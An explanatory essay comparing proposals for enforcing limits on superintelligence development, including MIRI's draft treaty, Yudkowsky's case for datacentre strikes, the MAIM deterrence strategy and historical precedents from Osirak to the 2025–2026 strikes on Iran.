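As a last resort, the draft permits "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks on AI projects, seizure of chips and military strikes. A member could take them against any country, inside or outside the treaty, if there was "credible evidence" that the country was developing superintelligence or about to start. The attacker would have to announce its targets and the conditions under which it would stop. It could not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government, and other members would promise not to retaliate.

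One government could decide on its own to attack. The council would review the attack later, but the United States or China could veto any finding against itself. Either country could bomb a building that inspectors could not visit without both countries' agreement. Scher and colleagues correctly say that no agreement can stop a country from defending itself, but their draft would also give the attacker legal cover based on evidence that nobody else had checked. The earlier draft in *If Anyone Builds It* is better on this point, because a majority of its 15-member council could condemn the attack.

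#### Why Yudkowsky names air strikes

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky gives several reasons for saying openly that states might have to strike a rogue datacentre. He is mainly worried that unclear threats start wars. On one view, Hitler invaded Poland in 1939 partly because he mistook polite British warnings for weakness. A similar misunderstanding may have led Saddam Hussein to invade Kuwait in 1990. Yudkowsky also wants it understood that governments would enforce this treaty, because there are some they never enforce. And he expected critics to say he had forgotten about enforcement if he didn't mention strikes.

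Yudkowsky imagines that North Korea, which has around 50 nuclear bombs, steals chips and builds an unmonitored datacentre. Diplomats would tell North Korea that the United States and China were terrified and would destroy the datacentre with conventional weapons unless it was shut down. If North Korea refused, the two countries would strike. Yudkowsky doubts that North Korea would retaliate with nuclear weapons, since it would expect to end up worse off. He also thinks the risk of nuclear retaliation should not stop the strike, because everyone's lives are at stake.

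Kuwait supports his argument better than Poland does. About a week before Iraq invaded, the American ambassador told Saddam that the United States had no opinion on his border dispute with Kuwait. But Britain had publicly promised in March 1939 to defend Poland. Hitler may have understood that warning but not believed it, because he had seen Britain give way over Czechoslovakia the year before. Even a clear threat is unlikely to deter a state that doesn't expect it to be carried out.

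A rough calculation shows when a strike would be worth the risk. Let *d* be the chance that the datacentre would kill everyone, *r* the fraction of that danger the strike removes, *w* the chance of nuclear retaliation and *K* the number of people it would kill. The strike saves lives on average if

*d* × *r* × 8 billion > *w* × *K*

As an invented example, assume that a strike has a one in ten chance of provoking nuclear retaliation, and let *d* be the chance that everyone dies if there is no strike. If North Korea's retaliation would kill ten million people, a completely effective strike is justified when *d* is above 1 in 8,000. If a war with China would kill a billion, *d* has to be above 1.25 per cent, or 12.5 per cent if the strike removes only a tenth of the danger. Somebody with Yudkowsky's beliefs would strike in all three cases. A government that thinks superintelligence is unlikely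 to kill anyone would not strike in any of them, and if American leaders expressed that view, China would have good reason to doubt an American threat.

### Deterrence without a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states will restrain one another even if they never sign an agreement. A country that builds a superintelligence endangers every other country if it loses control of it, and might dominate them all if it keeps control. Rivals therefore have a reason to wreck the project before it succeeds, and a government that expects this has less reason to start.

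They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. But nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to disable a project before it becomes dangerous. The attacks would escalate in steps:

1. spying on developers
2. covert sabotage, such as making chips fail more often
3. open cyberattacks on datacentres or power plants
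4. physical attacks on the same targets
5. wider hostilities, including threats to things unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain these steps to one another in advance, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war. They would put large datacentres far from cities and discourage countries from building them underground, which would take three to five times as long as normal construction anyway. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly limited their missile defences in 1972 to keep both sides vulnerable.

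MAIM could also lead to a treaty. A country that feared sabotage might admit inspectors to prove that a datacentre was only serving customers, and rivals might agree on joint off-switches. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades. They share Yudkowsky's view that an agreement must be backed by force, but they think the threat of force can come before the agreement.

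#### Adding an international body

A later proposal, the Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, would combine MAIM with an international organisation that controls most of the computing power used for frontier AI. The organisation would gather chips in a few secure, remote sites, develop AI there and give its members access. A member that broke the rules would lose access first to the best models, then to all advanced models, and finally to computing power.

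The organisation's members could also act without its permission. A vote by roughly 30 per cent of them would be enough to switch off computing sites, and in an extreme case one country could bomb a site. These powers are partly meant to protect members if somebody takes over the organisation.

This avoids MIRI's problem with vetoes, but it would let 30 per cent of members shut down AI on which the other 70 per cent depended. That minority might threaten a shutdown over something unrelated, such as trade. The United States and China would also have to put most of their frontier computing under somebody else's control. The hope is that countries such as France and Britain could press them to join, partly by announcing in advance what might make them intervene. That would mean threatening the United States, an ally with much stronger armed forces.

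### Seeing a violation in time

Hendrycks has suggested that one red line should be thousands of AIs doing AI research with no people involved. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this leaves almost no time to respond, and that a country can approach the line in small steps. Such steps have already begun at Anthropic, where Claude does some of the AI research, and there is no obvious point at which China would decide to attack as Claude's share grows towards all of it.

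MIRI also argues that the plan is circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade rivals to accept inspections, but a government may need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that watching a rival's progress is harder than MAIM's supporters admit.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most projections put months or years between fully automated research and superintelligence, and that a vague red line can still work. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be. This argument works well for a sudden act, such as taking down a power grid, but less well for automation that increases a little every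 month. MIRI would base deterrence on chip factories and large clusters, which outsiders can monitor more easily. The threat would then enforce much the same limits as a treaty.

### Whether the threat would deter

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, point out that a country which gives in to the threat loses its AI project, and a country which ignores it loses the project at worst. So it might as well try. Suppose success is worth *V*, a wrecked project costs *C*, and the chance of successful sabotage is *s*. Racing pays if

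(1 − *s*) × *V* > *s* × *C*

Even with a 90 per cent chance of sabotage, a state can expect to gain from racing if it values success at more than nine times the cost of the project. A government that hoped to dominate the world would value success far more highly than that.

Sabotage is also unlikely to work as often as 90 per cent of the time. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can go back to the last good one. In the war games MIRI describes, sabotage and even air strikes slowed AI development but never stopped it. A government could threaten a rival's wider economy or armed forces instead, but that would make war more likely.

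Hendrycks and Khoja think delay is useful by itself. A country that keeps racing has to spend money on defences, and it shows its rivals what it intends by ignoring warnings. They also argue that a race to superintelligence would create a danger of war with or without MAIM, since a country like Russia might attack if it saw no other way to avoid defeat. They are probably right about that danger, but if the United States and China are both preparing to sabotage each other, an ordinary fault in a cooling system could look like an attack. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, worries instead that countries may not consider AI progress threatening enough to justify military action.

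### What an attack can destroy

Datacentres are easy to hit. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon datacentres in the United Arab Emirates, and a third in Bahrain was damaged. Iran's Fars news agency said the Bahrain site was targeted deliberately because of its military role, but RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* attributes the damage there to debris from a nearby strike. The attacks were probably the first deliberate air strikes on datacentres, according to Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026). They disrupted banking, payments and delivery apps across the region, which is a good reason to keep frontier training away from the computers that run banks.

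An attack on a datacentre has to come before training finishes, because a finished model can be copied and run elsewhere. The damage could last for years in a country that cannot buy replacement chips. It might be less lasting in China, which could make some of its own chips, or in the United States, which has dozens of other large sites.

### Iraq, Syria and Iran

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. Iraq never rebuilt it, so the attack closed off one possible route to a bomb. But Osirak was open to international inspectors, who would have made it hard to produce plutonium there unnoticed. After the attack, Saddam Hussein began a much larger secret programme to enrich uranium. Its staff reportedly grew from about 400 to 7,000, and inspectors learned its full extent only after Iraq's defeat in 1991.

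Israel had more success in 2007, when it bombed a reactor in Syria. Syria cleared the site and is not known to have built another reactor. It had relied on North Korean help that it could not easily replace, which suggests that force works best when combined with control over supplies.

Scher and colleagues cite the American and British bombing of Iraq in December 1998 as a precedent for enforcement, but the episode is also a warning. UN inspectors left just before the bombing and could not return for almost four years. In 2003 the United States invaded, partly because it wrongly believed that Iraq had active weapons programmes.

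The IAEA inspected Iranian nuclear facilities almost daily until Israel and the United States bombed them in June 2025. According to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, inspectors still could not locate 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in November 2026, although Trump had said the attack "obliterated" the programme. With further enrichment, that could be enough for about ten bombs. Satellite images show vehicles near the tunnels where Iran stored such material, but not what they were doing.

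Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. No inspector has seen the plant, and its exact location remains unconfirmed, according to Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile*.

The strikes almost certainly delayed Iran, since they damaged its main enrichment sites. But nobody outside the country can say by how long, because the inspectors who could have measured the damage have lost access. Even after the strikes, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, and Trump has said the war was meant to prevent an Iranian bomb. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Iran now argues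 that it does not have to accept full inspections while the United States threatens to attack it.

Iran also accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' authority as cover for military strikes. Both wars followed IAEA findings, though that does not prove inspectors helped to plan them. An AI treaty would face the same suspicion, because MIRI's plan needs a register of every large cluster. A register that lists locations and numbers of chips would help an attacker choose targets. China might hide a datacentre because it feared an attack, even if it had no plan to break the limits.

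A treaty could reduce the fear of being attacked if its members promised not to attack any country that admits inspectors and switches off disputed chips. MIRI's draft treaty comes close, since it requires an attack to end once the coalition confirms that the forbidden work has stopped, but it does not guarantee the safety of a country that cooperates from the start.
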